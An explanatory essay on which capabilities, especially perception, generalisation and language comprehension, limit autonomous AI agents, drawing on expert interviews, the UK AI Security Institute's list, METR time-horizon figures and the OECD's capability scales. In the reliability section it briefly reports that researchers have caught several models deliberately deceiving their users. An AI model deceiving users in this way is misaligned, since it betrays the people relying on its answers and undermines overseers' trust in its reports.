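# Perception, generalisation and language comprehension as bottlenecks for autonomous AI

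## Autonomy, bottlenecks and the three capabilities

An autonomous AI system pursues a task over many steps without a person directing or correcting it. Autonomy comes in degrees. A chatbot that answers a single question has almost none, while there is a good deal in a program that receives the instruction "book me a trip to Lisbon in May", uses a dozen websites and returns a confirmed itinerary. Researchers usually call such a program an agent.

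Three capabilities recur in discussions of what keeps AI agents from working alone for longer. Perception means turning images, sound, screens or sensor readings into a description of the situation that the system can act on. Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Language comprehension means understanding what words refer to, the concepts they express, and the rules that sentences follow or state, including rules about what the system may not do. How much weaknesses in these capabilities limit agents matters to anyone who wants to use one. It also matters to people assessing how dangerous an agent could be, because some safety arguments rely on the claim that a system lacks an ability it would need to cause a particular harm.

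### The agent loop

Nearly every agent runs the same loop. It observes, interprets what it has observed, chooses an action, acts, and observes again. The idea is about as old as the field. In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, John McCarthy recalled a program he had proposed twenty years earlier. It would deduce from stored sentences that it should perform a certain act, then decide again in the new situation the act created. Neural networks have mostly replaced the logic, but the loop is the same.

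For the trip to Lisbon, the user asks for a flight and a hotel for under 900 euros in total, with nothing non-refundable, and adds, "check with me before you pay". The agent opens an airline's website and receives a screenshot. It needs perception to work out that a grey rectangle is a date picker, that the calendar shows June and not May, and that a cookie notice is covering the search button. It needs language comprehension to compare the page with the request. If the small print says only airport taxes are refundable, the fare is non-refundable for this user's purposes, even if that word appears nowhere on the page. The instruction to check before paying is a rule about the agent's own conduct, and the agent must still follow it forty steps later, when the button reads "Confirm" and doesn't mention paying.

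Generalisation affects every step, most visibly the choice of action. The agent may have seen thousands of booking sites in training but never this one, which empties the basket whenever the visitor presses the back button. A person who loses the basket once stops pressing the button. Whether an agent does the same depends on how well what it learned elsewhere carries over. After acting, the agent has to look again to see whether its click had any effect. If it misreads the result, it starts the next round with a mistaken view of the page, which is why small errors add up over long tasks.

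Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, tested agents on tasks from the researcher's own work. One task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, transferred some of the article to Substack but had serious trouble with the footnotes. The researcher gave a 10% chance that an AI could do the whole task by the end of 2026, even very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. This is one person's trial of one product, but it illustrates why such failures are hard to diagnose. The agent could have misread the screen, failed to adapt to an unfamiliar editor, or lacked a suitable way to insert a footnote, and the result would look much the same in each case.

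### How a language model becomes an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model. Its training begins with text, which the developer splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, training reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The network picks up a good deal of grammar and geography without separate instruction, because they help with prediction. The result is a program that continues texts. If a user enters a request for a flight, the program may well continue with more requests for flights, as in a travel forum.

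Further training turns a model that continues text into one that carries out requests. Developers typically show the model examples of good responses and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure marks each attempt, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from human raters, a second model that predicts what raters would prefer, or an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests. For an agent, an attempt can be an entire run of actions, with one score at the end for whether the right flight is in the basket. Such training is easiest when the result is easy to check. It is much harder to write a program that verifies whether the user would have liked the hotel than one that verifies a date and a price.

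To build a vision-language model, developers commonly add an encoder to a language model. The encoder divides a picture into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers of the same form as those that represent tokens, so the model can process picture and text together. The model cannot use any detail that the encoder drops in its later reasoning, unless the agent looks again at higher magnification.

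Such a model still only produces output, so to act it writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to click at certain coordinates or run a search. The harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act, carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The harness also stores notes when a task outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, and it can pause at fixed points until a person approves. A developer could build the Lisbon agent so that no payment goes through without the user's click, and the rule about checking first would then no longer depend on the model's comprehension alone. A test of an agent therefore tests the model and harness together, and the same model can succeed with one harness and fail with another.

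### What makes a capability a bottleneck

A bottleneck is a capability whose weakness limits the whole system even when its other capabilities improve. Economists have used the same idea since the 1960s, when William Baumol observed that the weakest sector can hold back productivity growth in a whole economy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, written when GPT-4 was new, applies it to AI with a toy economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size. This follows if each activity takes half of all labour and people want the two products in fixed proportion. The labour needed for the old level of output then falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505, so total output can rise by a factor of 1/0.505, or about 1.98, and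 even an infinite speed-up in writing would not raise that factor above 2.

The essay's second example, a research process, is closer to an agent's work. The process has two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes, and each depends on the other. If AI automates only the summaries, people still have to pipette before anyone can write the next paper.

In both examples, one input cannot substitute for another. Suppose an agent scores 0.6 on perception and 0.9 on both generalisation and language comprehension. If overall performance were the average of the three, it would be 0.8, and perfecting the two stronger capabilities would raise it to about 0.87. If it were the minimum of the three, it would be 0.6, and perfecting the stronger two would change nothing. Real tasks lie between these extremes, and the term "bottleneck" is more apt the closer a task is to the minimum.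 Bottlenecks can also move. Under the minimum rule, once perception reaches 0.9, improving it further has no effect until the other two capabilities improve.

A weak capability is a bottleneck only when a task depends on it. An agent that is very poor at identifying birds by their song can still book a trip, but the same weakness would severely limit an agent that monitors wildlife. Claims about bottlenecks therefore need to specify a task, and a low benchmark score is not enough to support them.

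Bottlenecks are also commonly confused with capabilities that are hard to build but easy to work around. Reading a cluttered web page from its pixels is difficult, but many pages carry their content as text in the underlying code, and some airlines offer a direct programming interface. A harness can therefore often give the agent the information it needs without a screenshot. Perception then stops limiting that part of the job, even though the model's perception has not improved. It becomes a limit again when a seat map is available only as an image.

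A system can also get around a bottleneck by using people. Yampolskiy's 2012 paper on classifying the hard problems of AI, *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, describes a cheque-cashing system called Cyphermint, in which human workers compared a customer's photograph with the one taken at enrolment. According to the paper, it was more accurate than any biometric system. This was sensible engineering, but relying on people makes a system less autonomous, so an assessment of what limits autonomous systems should count only workarounds that don't involve people.

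### Why these three looked hardest

Long before language models, AI researchers half-jokingly used the term "AI-complete" for the problems they expected to solve last. The Jargon File's *AI-complete*, an entry in a glossary of programmers' slang, applies the term to problems whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence. The name plays on "NP-complete", which describes a family of mathematical problems for which a fast method for any one would yield a fast method for all. The entry's two examples are building a system that sees as well as a human and building one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. Both look like self-contained modules, but every attempt up to 1993 had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need.

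Stuart Shapiro's 1990s encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* explains the reasons at more length. Understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would already be a complete intelligent system. Interpreting an image, in a broad enough sense, may also require general intelligence. To cope with new circumstances, robots must solve problems and learn. Shapiro also discusses software agents, or "softbots", which are much like the Lisbon agent and collect information on the internet for their human clients. He notes that they would need to understand the language in the files they find, and perhaps need general reasoning to find their way around.

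If the claim of AI-completeness were right, nobody could fully remove one bottleneck without removing them all, so there would be little point in discussing them separately. Yampolskiy tried to make the claim precise by imagining a "human oracle", a function that can compute whatever any human mind can. He calls a problem AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and if every other problem the oracle can solve can be converted into it by a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) procedure. The Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, meets this definition because one can pose any problem as a question and treat its solution as the expected reply. Chess does not, because a starting position holds too little information to encode arbitrary questions.

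The argument is sound for complete, human-level mastery of an unrestricted problem. It leaves open how far a system can get without complete mastery, and in practice systems have got a long way. The same paper lists programming from a plain-language description as a task that no program could then do outside strictly restricted domains. Coding agents now do a great deal of this programming, even though no one solved vision first.

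Moravec's paradox offers a reason why perception and movement have been harder for machines than abstract reasoning. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, while engineers struggled to make them see and move as well as a twelve-month-old baby. He argued that natural selection has refined sight and movement for so long that they work well and feel effortless, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard because humans are still bad at it. If he is right, how hard a skill feels is a poor guide to how much machinery it requires. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* adds that this explanation only works for old skills, because selection is slow. Even a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to predominate in laboratory bacteria. The argument also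 assumes that a better design existed for evolution to find.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes nearly all of this in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He points out that nobody has ever tested the paradox by sampling tasks and plotting their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither group interesting, but leaving both out guarantees that the remaining tasks will be easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. Predictions based on the paradox have also been poor. Object recognition was a standard illustration of it until about 2012, when deep learning on graphics processors produced a sudden jump in performance. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired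 worked only in closed domains with fully specified rules, so "reasoning is easy" was never true of open-ended problems.

Narayanan's point about selection seems right, and it also applies to newer evidence. *KidVis* (2026) reports a substantial gap between vision-language models and humans on elementary visual tasks, finds that larger models do not improve in proportion to their size, and presents the gap as confirmation of Moravec's paradox. But a test that draws its tasks from what young children find easy can fill only one corner of Narayanan's chart. It provides useful evidence that current models have a real weakness in basic vision, but it cannot establish a general law about which abilities will be hard for machines.

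Unexpected circumstances are difficult for a different reason, and McCarthy's 1980 paper contains the classic statement of it. Crossing a river by rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and compatible. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. The Lisbon agent faces it immediately, because it can book a fare only if the card works, the name matches the passport, both legs use the same airport, the airline is not on strike, and so on without end.

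McCarthy used an old puzzle to show how serious the problem is. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. An "inventive dunce" proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. When he is told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Nothing in the wording refutes him, yet everyone else understands the puzzle, so comprehension evidently includes knowing which unstated possibilities to ignore.

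His remedy was a rule for jumping to conclusions, which he named circumscription. Let A be the known facts and P a property that they mention, here "prevents the crossing". For any candidate property Φ, the rule permits the inference:

(A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

In words, if Φ satisfies everything that the facts require of P, and everything with Φ also has P, then only things with Φ have P. Now let Φ be a property that nothing has. If the facts do not require any obstacle to exist, this empty property meets both conditions, and we conclude that nothing prevents the crossing. If we add the fact that the boat leaks, that conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if one has taken all the relevant facts into account, and that outside puzzles it is only a conjecture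 that one should be ready to drop.

Language models contain no such rule. They learn from text what usually goes right and wrong with boats, and they assume the normal reading of a puzzle without being told to. It is unclear whether they revise that reading when the situation changes. *LLM+AL* (2025) tested this on 2024 models with variants of the river puzzle that McCarthy had devised himself, such as one in which only one missionary and one cannibal can row. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra generally failed, even after several rounds in which people pointed out their mistakes. Developers have since replaced all of those models, so the result doesn't show how current ones perform, but it is still a good test to change one condition of a familiar problem and see whether the answer changes with it.

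People tend to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. This is called the AI effect, and in Shapiro's words it leaves AI "with only its failures". Lists of the capabilities that machines still lack change for the same reason, as people replace each solved problem with a harder one.

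## Asking experts what AI still lacks

One way to find out what holds AI systems back is expert elicitation, in which researchers choose a group of people who build or study these systems, put a question to each of them and combine the answers by a stated procedure. The result depends heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. In the best-known surveys in the field, researchers ask experts to predict dates and don't ask about missing capabilities.

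### Surveys of dates

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people and 352 answered. The respondents estimated how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist by various future years. The survey defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, by 2061. But some respondents were highly confident that it would arrive within a decade, and others gave it only a 10% chance by the end of the century.

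Two respondents who give the same date may have different reasons for it. Suppose both say 2060. One thinks current methods will work but the computing power will be too expensive until then. The other thinks a basic idea is missing and guesses that somebody will have it in a few decades. A sudden fall in chip prices should change the first forecast and hardly affect the second, but the survey records the same number for both. A regulator also can't learn from the date what to look out for before 2060.

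Experts' forecast dates are easier to check than reasons such as "AI lacks common sense", which commit them to much less. If respondents give many events a 30% chance of happening by 2030, anyone can check in 2030 whether about 30% of them happened.

### Cremer's interviews

Carla Zoe Cremer, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts between 2019 and early 2020 for *Deep limitations* (2021). She wanted their reasons and did not ask for numerical predictions. She had two complaints about the earlier surveys. The first was that authors at a machine-learning conference are experts on machine learning but not obviously the right people to ask about intelligence. The second was that experts without forecasting training tend to predict badly, even in their own field.

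All the interviewees received the same prompt about the limitations of deep learning as a route to HLMI. Deep learning here means training neural networks with many layers from end to end, as developers do with language models. Cremer's definition of HLMI is less demanding than that of Grace and colleagues. It covers any system, or collection of systems, that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require, whatever the system costs to run. She acknowledged that no such tests existed, so interviewees were free to choose which abilities mattered. Their answers varied widely, from adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small deliberate changes to an input so that a network misreads it, to conscious perception.

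Cremer deliberately chose a mixed sample of eight machine-learning researchers, seven other computer scientists, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Seven were professors and three were doctoral candidates. She favoured people who were nearby or already familiar with the idea of HLMI, so most worked in London, Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco area, and 23 of the 25 were white men. Several women but no men declined to take part. Cremer wanted a variety of arguments and didn't try to measure how common each one was, so the study can show that a serious researcher thought deep learning lacked some ability, but not how many agreed.

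Cremer's semi-structured interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. She had a guide with core questions but let people explain themselves at length. She asked what deep learning would never be able to do, whether success at image recognition showed that networks understand concepts, and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. She adapted the questions to each person, so she didn't ask a philosopher about adversarial attacks or a machine-learning researcher about how children develop.

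She then went through the recordings and notes and listed every limitation that interviewees had named, in their own terminology, without ranking the entries or merging similar ones. To find the sources of disagreement, she sorted arguments into optimistic and pessimistic ones and looked for themes that both sides used to reach opposite conclusions. Abstraction was one such theme, because pessimists said that networks don't form abstractions and so have limits, while optimists said that they do and so have potential. Cremer did all the interviewing and coding herself, so we can't tell whether a second reader would have picked out the same themes. She describes her list of themes as subjective by nature.

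The interviewees named 40 limitations. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) later restated most of them as abilities that a system would need to gain, several of which involve perception, generalisation or language comprehension. The perception abilities include visual question answering (answering open-ended questions about an image) and object permanence (representing things as still existing when they are out of sight). For generalisation, a system would need to apply what it learned in one domain to another and to learn from small amounts of data. The language abilities include grammar (building and parsing sentences according to rules) and reading comprehension, which includes following themes and the relations between characters in a long story.

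Several entries concern concepts, including variable binding and disentanglement. Variable binding means attaching symbols to learned representations so that the system can reuse them. To understand "Anna gave Ben the key", a system has to put Anna in the role of giver, and be able to put Ben in that role when the names are swapped. Disentanglement means separating the components of an observation so that the system can recognise them in new combinations. A system that represents colour and shape separately can recognise a blue banana without having seen one. Some entries probably describe the same problem under two names, so the exact count of 40 matters little.

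Cremer found five questions on which the disagreement turned:

- whether networks form abstract representations effectively;
- whether their ability to generalise should make anyone optimistic;
- whether deep learning can build compact causal models that explain the world, and whether it needs to;
- whether a complex enough environment is sufficient for a system to develop long-term planning;
- whether a system must learn by intervening in a real environment, and whether deep learning allows for that.

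On abstraction, optimists pointed out that networks find useful representations of their surroundings without built-in human knowledge of the subject. They saw no reason why more data and computing power would not improve these representations further. Pessimists, often drawing on what they knew of animal intelligence, replied that the representations were not abstract or disentangled enough. Their evidence was that networks needed disproportionately more data for each new feature, whereas a system with the right concepts should be able to reuse them with little extra data. Both sides could accept the same experimental results, because success at a task shows that a representation is good enough for that task but not how abstract it is. Cremer suggested defining measures of abstraction and then testing whether networks trained with more computing power score higher on them.

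On generalisation, the optimists were impressed by how well trained networks perform on test data. One pessimist thought deep learning had very good solutions for well-defined problems with large amounts of labelled data, and that this "doesn't describe many tasks we care about". The dispute is partly about what "generalisation" means. In machine learning, test data are usually new examples from the same source as the training data, so a network can generalise well in that sense and still fail under distribution shift, when the cases it is used on differ in kind from those it was trained on. Cremer noticed that her interviewees used the term in different senses and did not try to settle which was right.

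Most of these arguments reflected a broader disagreement about scale. Optimists found it plausible that researchers had already made all the basic discoveries, and one thought existing techniques would certainly work with as much computation as evolution had used. Pessimists expected that essential insights were missing, and one called the belief in continued progress "blind faith unsupported by facts". Few people on either side were certain. The optimist who cited evolution also argued that several plausible views of the field imply even odds of HLMI within ten years, so anyone who puts the chance at 0.1% must be over 99% sure that all of those views are wrong.

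### From a list to a map

A list of 40 limitations gives no hint about which to watch. If some abilities make others possible, progress on those should be an early sign of progress elsewhere. Cremer and Whittlestone call such milestones canaries, after the birds that miners once took underground to warn them of bad air. Their method starts from an event that someone wants to anticipate, such as the arrival of HLMI, and then has three steps:

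1. Experts list milestones on the way to the event. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking people about what they know at first hand, such as the limits of methods they use every day, and turning each limitation into a milestone.
2. The experts draw arrows between milestones. An arrow from A to B means, at a minimum, that progress on A allows further progress on B. A group can also agree on a stronger meaning, for instance that B is impossible without A. Members can draw separate maps and merge them in discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.
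3. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks, meaning a single milestone that controls access to an important later one.

An invented example shows how the counting works. Suppose the event is that the Lisbon agent books whole trips unsupervised, and a group of experts settles on five milestones before it: perception (reading the screen correctly), memory (keeping track of earlier steps), adapting to unfamiliar websites, noticing its own errors, and keeping to the user's rules. The group agrees that the agent needs perception to adapt to a new site and to notice errors such as a failed click. It needs memory to notice errors, since it has to know what it was trying to do, and to keep to a rule it read forty steps ago. Adapting, noticing errors and keeping to the rules each lead directly to the event.

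The experts disagree about the direction of an eighth arrow, between perception and memory. Some put perception first because an agent that misreads the screen has nothing worth storing, while others put memory first because an agent can't interpret a page without recalling the previous one.

| Milestone | Agreed arrows lead to | Total if perception supports memory | Total if memory supports perception |
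|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | adapting, noticing errors | 3 | 2 |
| Memory | noticing errors, keeping to rules | 2 | 3 |
| Adapting to unfamiliar sites | the event | 1 | 1 |
| Noticing errors | the event | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping to rules | the event | 1 | 1 |

Whether perception or memory is the canary depends on the direction of one disputed arrow. If the group leaves that arrow out, they tie at two arrows each. Both qualify as bottlenecks whichever way the arrow points, because memory is the only route to keeping the rules and perception is the only route to adapting.

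To try the method on HLMI, Cremer and Whittlestone used the limitations from the 25 interviews and proposed three candidate canaries:

- *Representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement*. They suggested that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all rest on these.
- *Flexible memory*, meaning the ability to store knowledge in a form that the system can retrieve, reuse and update.
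- *Positing unobservables*, the ability to use concepts that don't appear in the visible features of a scene, such as number or someone's intention.

Flexible memory is the candidate they explain most fully. One arrow leads into it, from compact representations, because storing raw input would take too much room. Five arrows lead out to abilities that depend on it. A system can't reinterpret old information unless it can retrieve and alter it. Learning from a changing stream of data and learning continuously both require revising what is stored. Acting when rewards come late requires a record of past actions, and drawing analogies requires a stored case to compare with the present one.

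The two authors drew this map alone and call it "far from definitive". The value of their method comes from having a varied group of experts debate the arrows, and no such group had debated these. They also expect later revisions to add arrows, which could turn other milestones into canaries. The number of arrows also depends on how finely they divide the milestones. Their list defines "learning from dynamic data" and "continual learning" in nearly the same way, and if the two are one ability, flexible memory has four outgoing arrows instead of five.

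They defend using uncertain maps on the grounds that everyone already relies on one. A researcher who picks a project is betting on what it will unlock, and a regulator with no explicit map will rely on some individual's private guess. Since missing a major development would be worse than watching a few milestones that don't lead to one, they suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary. This is reasonable as long as watching takes little effort. But as they point out, a warning is useful only if there is a delay between the canary and what follows, and a low threshold does not ensure one. They also concede that a good map of which advances unlock others could help developers reach major developments sooner.

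### The UK institute's list

In October 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a newer list in *Understanding AI Trajectories*. In it, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues asked what stands between current systems and AI that could automate most cognitive labour. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with its research staff. They then drew up eight indicators of progress, appraised the evidence so far for each, and suggested what further evidence to look for. AISI's summary for general readers, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, describes six limitations.

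One gap is performance on tasks that are hard to verify. AI systems have already matched human experts in parts of mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. Strategic decisions are harder to check because their effects may take years to appear and are hard to trace to any one choice. Winning officially judged contests that no program can grade, such as essay prizes, would be a sign of progress.

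Another gap is long tasks, on which people kept an advantage once the work took more than a few hours. The institute relied here on METR, a research organisation that measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. At the time, METR's figures for software tasks were doubling about every seven months. If that continued, models would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030. Complex environments are listed separately because real work involves interruptions, other people and competing priorities. The institute's example was a trial in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine, which did not make a profit.

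Reliability covers the errors that systems make with apparent confidence. AISI adds that some of these errors may not reflect any lack of ability. Training may have rewarded confident claims, or a model may be deceiving its users on purpose, as researchers have caught several doing. Adaptability means learning on the job. Some interviewees thought AGI, the institute's shorthand for AI that could automate most cognitive labour, would be impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. On original insight, the last item, most interviewees agreed that current systems failed to produce new ideas of scientific value, and that agents built to write papers mostly recycled existing work or pursued uninteresting hypotheses.

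None of these six is about seeing, handling objects or understanding words, largely because of how the institute set up the study. It asked about cognitive labour, which excludes most of what a robot does. It also interviewed mainly people who expect further scaling of language models to be enough, because it wanted to study barriers to AGI in the relatively near future. It warns that the result does not represent the full range of expert opinion. Someone who believes that scaling will suffice is unlikely to say that models lack variable binding, and will instead name the kinds of task on which today's models do badly. Cremer, who had also sought out philosophers and psychologists, got entries about the nature of concepts. A capability's absence from the institute's list is therefore weak evidence that anyone has solved it.

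Several of the institute's items do have close relatives among those that Cremer's interviewees named more than five years earlier.

| Cremer's interviewees, 2019–20 | Nearest item in AISI's summary, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Navigating environments with unclear rewards and slow feedback | Hard-to-verify tasks; complex environments |
| Breaking tasks into smaller parts; planning | Long tasks |
| Estimating uncertainty | Reliability |
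| Flexible memory; continual learning | Adaptability |
| Forming theories and hypotheses | Original insight |
| Grammar; reading comprehension; visual question answering | None |

The match between the two studies is loose because they used different terms and different experts. Still, a limitation is more likely to be a real obstacle if pessimists and optimists named it in 2019 and believers in scaling named it again in 2025 than if it appears in only one list.

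### How the lists have held up

Cremer finished her interviews shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, so the list records what experts thought AI lacked just before language models became much more capable. Grammar is the clearest example of something on the list that AI no longer lacks. Current chatbots write page after page with hardly a grammatical error. GPT-2 was already writing mostly grammatical paragraphs in 2019, so this item may have been out of date when the interviewee named it.

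Even this item is complicated by its wording, which refers to building and decomposing sentences "according to correct grammatical rules". *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) disputes the assumption behind that phrase. Researchers often treat a language model's failure to follow strict symbolic rules as evidence that it doesn't handle language as people do. The paper suggests that such failures may be "a feature rather than a bug", because natural languages are not built from neatly separable rules. If that is right, models have met the item in the sense that matters, and strict rule-following was the wrong standard. Someone who keeps that standard can still say that models produce correct sentences in the wrong way.

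This also affects the map of canaries, where Cremer and Whittlestone drew an arrow from variable binding to grammar. AI systems now produce fluent grammar. If the arrow means that grammar is impossible without variable binding, networks must have acquired variable binding, and the warning sign appeared without people agreeing that it had. If language doesn't depend on separable rules, the arrow was probably wrong and networks learned grammar another way. If the arrow means only that progress in one helps the other, the map fits both accounts and can't be tested on this point. A group that wants its map to be useful should choose the stronger meaning wherever it is willing to risk being wrong.

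AI systems have also largely achieved mathematical reasoning, which the list describes as developing and searching for proofs and following logical deductions. AISI counted mathematics among the fields where systems performed at expert level in 2025. Visual question answering is a less clear case. Vision-language models routinely answer open-ended questions about pictures, which hardly any system did well in 2019, but the weakness in basic vision that *KidVis* measured is a reason not to count the item as met. Common sense, concept formation and transfer between domains remain in dispute, partly because nobody said in advance what would count as success. A few entries could never have worked as ordinary milestones. Interpretability, for instance, concerns what people can find out about a network, not what it can do.

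Experts who listed an ability that AI has since gained were not necessarily wrong. A researcher who said in 2019 that deep learning could not yet handle some aspect of language was describing the technology of the time, and only someone who added that it never would has turned out wrong. But the record does count against the expectation that abilities like grammar would need a new paradigm. Many of these abilities came from larger networks trained on more data, as the optimists had said they might. Heitmann and colleagues also attribute much of the progress on their own list to more computing power, though they are unsure how much further it will go without new research ideas.

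Whether the optimists were right also depends on what counts as the same method. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a collection of published arguments for the pessimistic view, defines "current methods" as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". Today's agents add reinforcement learning and a harness to the language model. An optimist will call these additions current methods, while a pessimist can say that researchers had to add some of what was missing. Cremer had warned that the definition of deep learning would change and that her data would be a poor guide beyond a few years.

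The institute's list is newer, but parts of it are already out of date. Performance on long tasks has changed most. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, less than half the seven months that the institute had used. By May, METR was reporting a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that. The statement that people keep an advantage after a few hours no longer holds for software tasks like METR's, when measured at a 50% success rate.

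Original insight now looks like two separate items, depending on whether a program can check the work. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and the company cautioned that the others could contain errors. Even if only a fraction are correct and interesting, it is hard to argue that AI systems produce nothing new of scientific value. Results are worse where no program can check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they fit the idea that much of what the institute called a lack of insight is the difficulty of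 training on hard-to-verify work, which it had listed separately.

Developments in 2026 have done least to settle the question of adaptability. Scores rose steeply on ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems on unfamiliar games, but working out a game within one session is different from doing a job better in June because of experience gained in May. A harness can store notes from May and feed them back to the model, which is often enough. It is unclear whether this amounts to the continual learning that some of the institute's interviewees considered essential, since the model's weights have not changed.

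Defenders of these lists respond to reports of progress by arguing that a system can do well on tests of a listed ability and still be limited by that ability in practice. This argument has considerable merit. A model that completes day-long tasks half the time has an impressive time horizon, but an employer who needs the work done every time will still assign someone to check it. Similarly, a model can answer most questions about photographs correctly but misread the calendar that the Lisbon agent depends on. Tests also tend to leave out the interruptions and ambiguous requests that led the institute to list complex environments separately.

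Experts could give this reply to any test. If passing never counts, an expert can keep an item on the list forever, and the list stops being evidence about machines. To avoid this, Cremer proposed that pessimists set tasks that would make them more optimistic if solved, and that optimists then try to solve them with deep learning. AISI did part of this by naming in advance what would count as progress, such as leading journals accepting AI-written papers. Experts could do the same for practical use. For example, someone who thinks perception will still hold back booking agents after they pass the benchmarks could say now how many unsupervised bookings, on which sites and with how few errors, would change their mind.

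## Rating AI against scales of human ability

Researchers can also look for bottlenecks by dividing human ability into parts, rating AI on each part and seeing where the ratings are lowest. The parts come from the study of people, so a weakness can show up even if no expert had thought of it. But a list of human abilities may not describe a machine well.

### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They rate AI on nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence.

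Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago to every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales and another 25 researchers reviewed them. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. The experts used formal tests where they could. For abilities with few tests, such as creativity, they relied on their own judgement and examples of individual systems.

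The OECD describes each level in a paragraph. In brief, three of the scales run as follows.

| Level | Language | Vision | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords in one language | Does one task in tightly controlled conditions, such as scanning barcodes | Repeats simple tasks in a fully known setting |
| 2 | Writes grammatically, with basic problem solving | Does specialised tasks despite some variation in lighting and position | Does predefined tasks in settings that vary a little |
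| 3 | Reliably gets meanings right, with some logic and social reasoning | Combines several subtasks and copes with known kinds of variation | Does multi-step tasks with loosely defined parts and works with people |
| 4 | Interprets context appropriately, in many languages | Copes with large changes in lighting and appearance, and learns from feedback | Pursues long, complex tasks and adapts as conditions change |
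| 5 | Grasps tone and humour, thinks critically and never stops learning | Matches human vision, even in unexpected conditions | Clarifies vague instructions, and refuses tasks that break legal or moral rules |

Of the nine scales, robotic intelligence comes closest to measuring autonomy, because a robot that works alone has to combine sight, movement, understanding and problem solving.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI as of November 2024 at level 3 on four scales: language; vision; creativity; and knowledge, learning and memory. It rates AI at level 2 on the other five. For vision, the experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring ones that worked fairly robustly. Half were at level 2 and only three reached level 4. The experts also rated 32 component skills, such as locating objects. For these ratings they used the research literature,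 a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT 4o.

Language models only just reached level 3 on the OECD's language scale. They knew a great deal and wrote well, but they reasoned poorly, made things up and couldn't learn as they went along. Whether that is enough for level 3 depends on the rule, which the OECD states in two ways. In one chapter it requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, while in another it states that AI can simulate "all aspects" up to its rated level.

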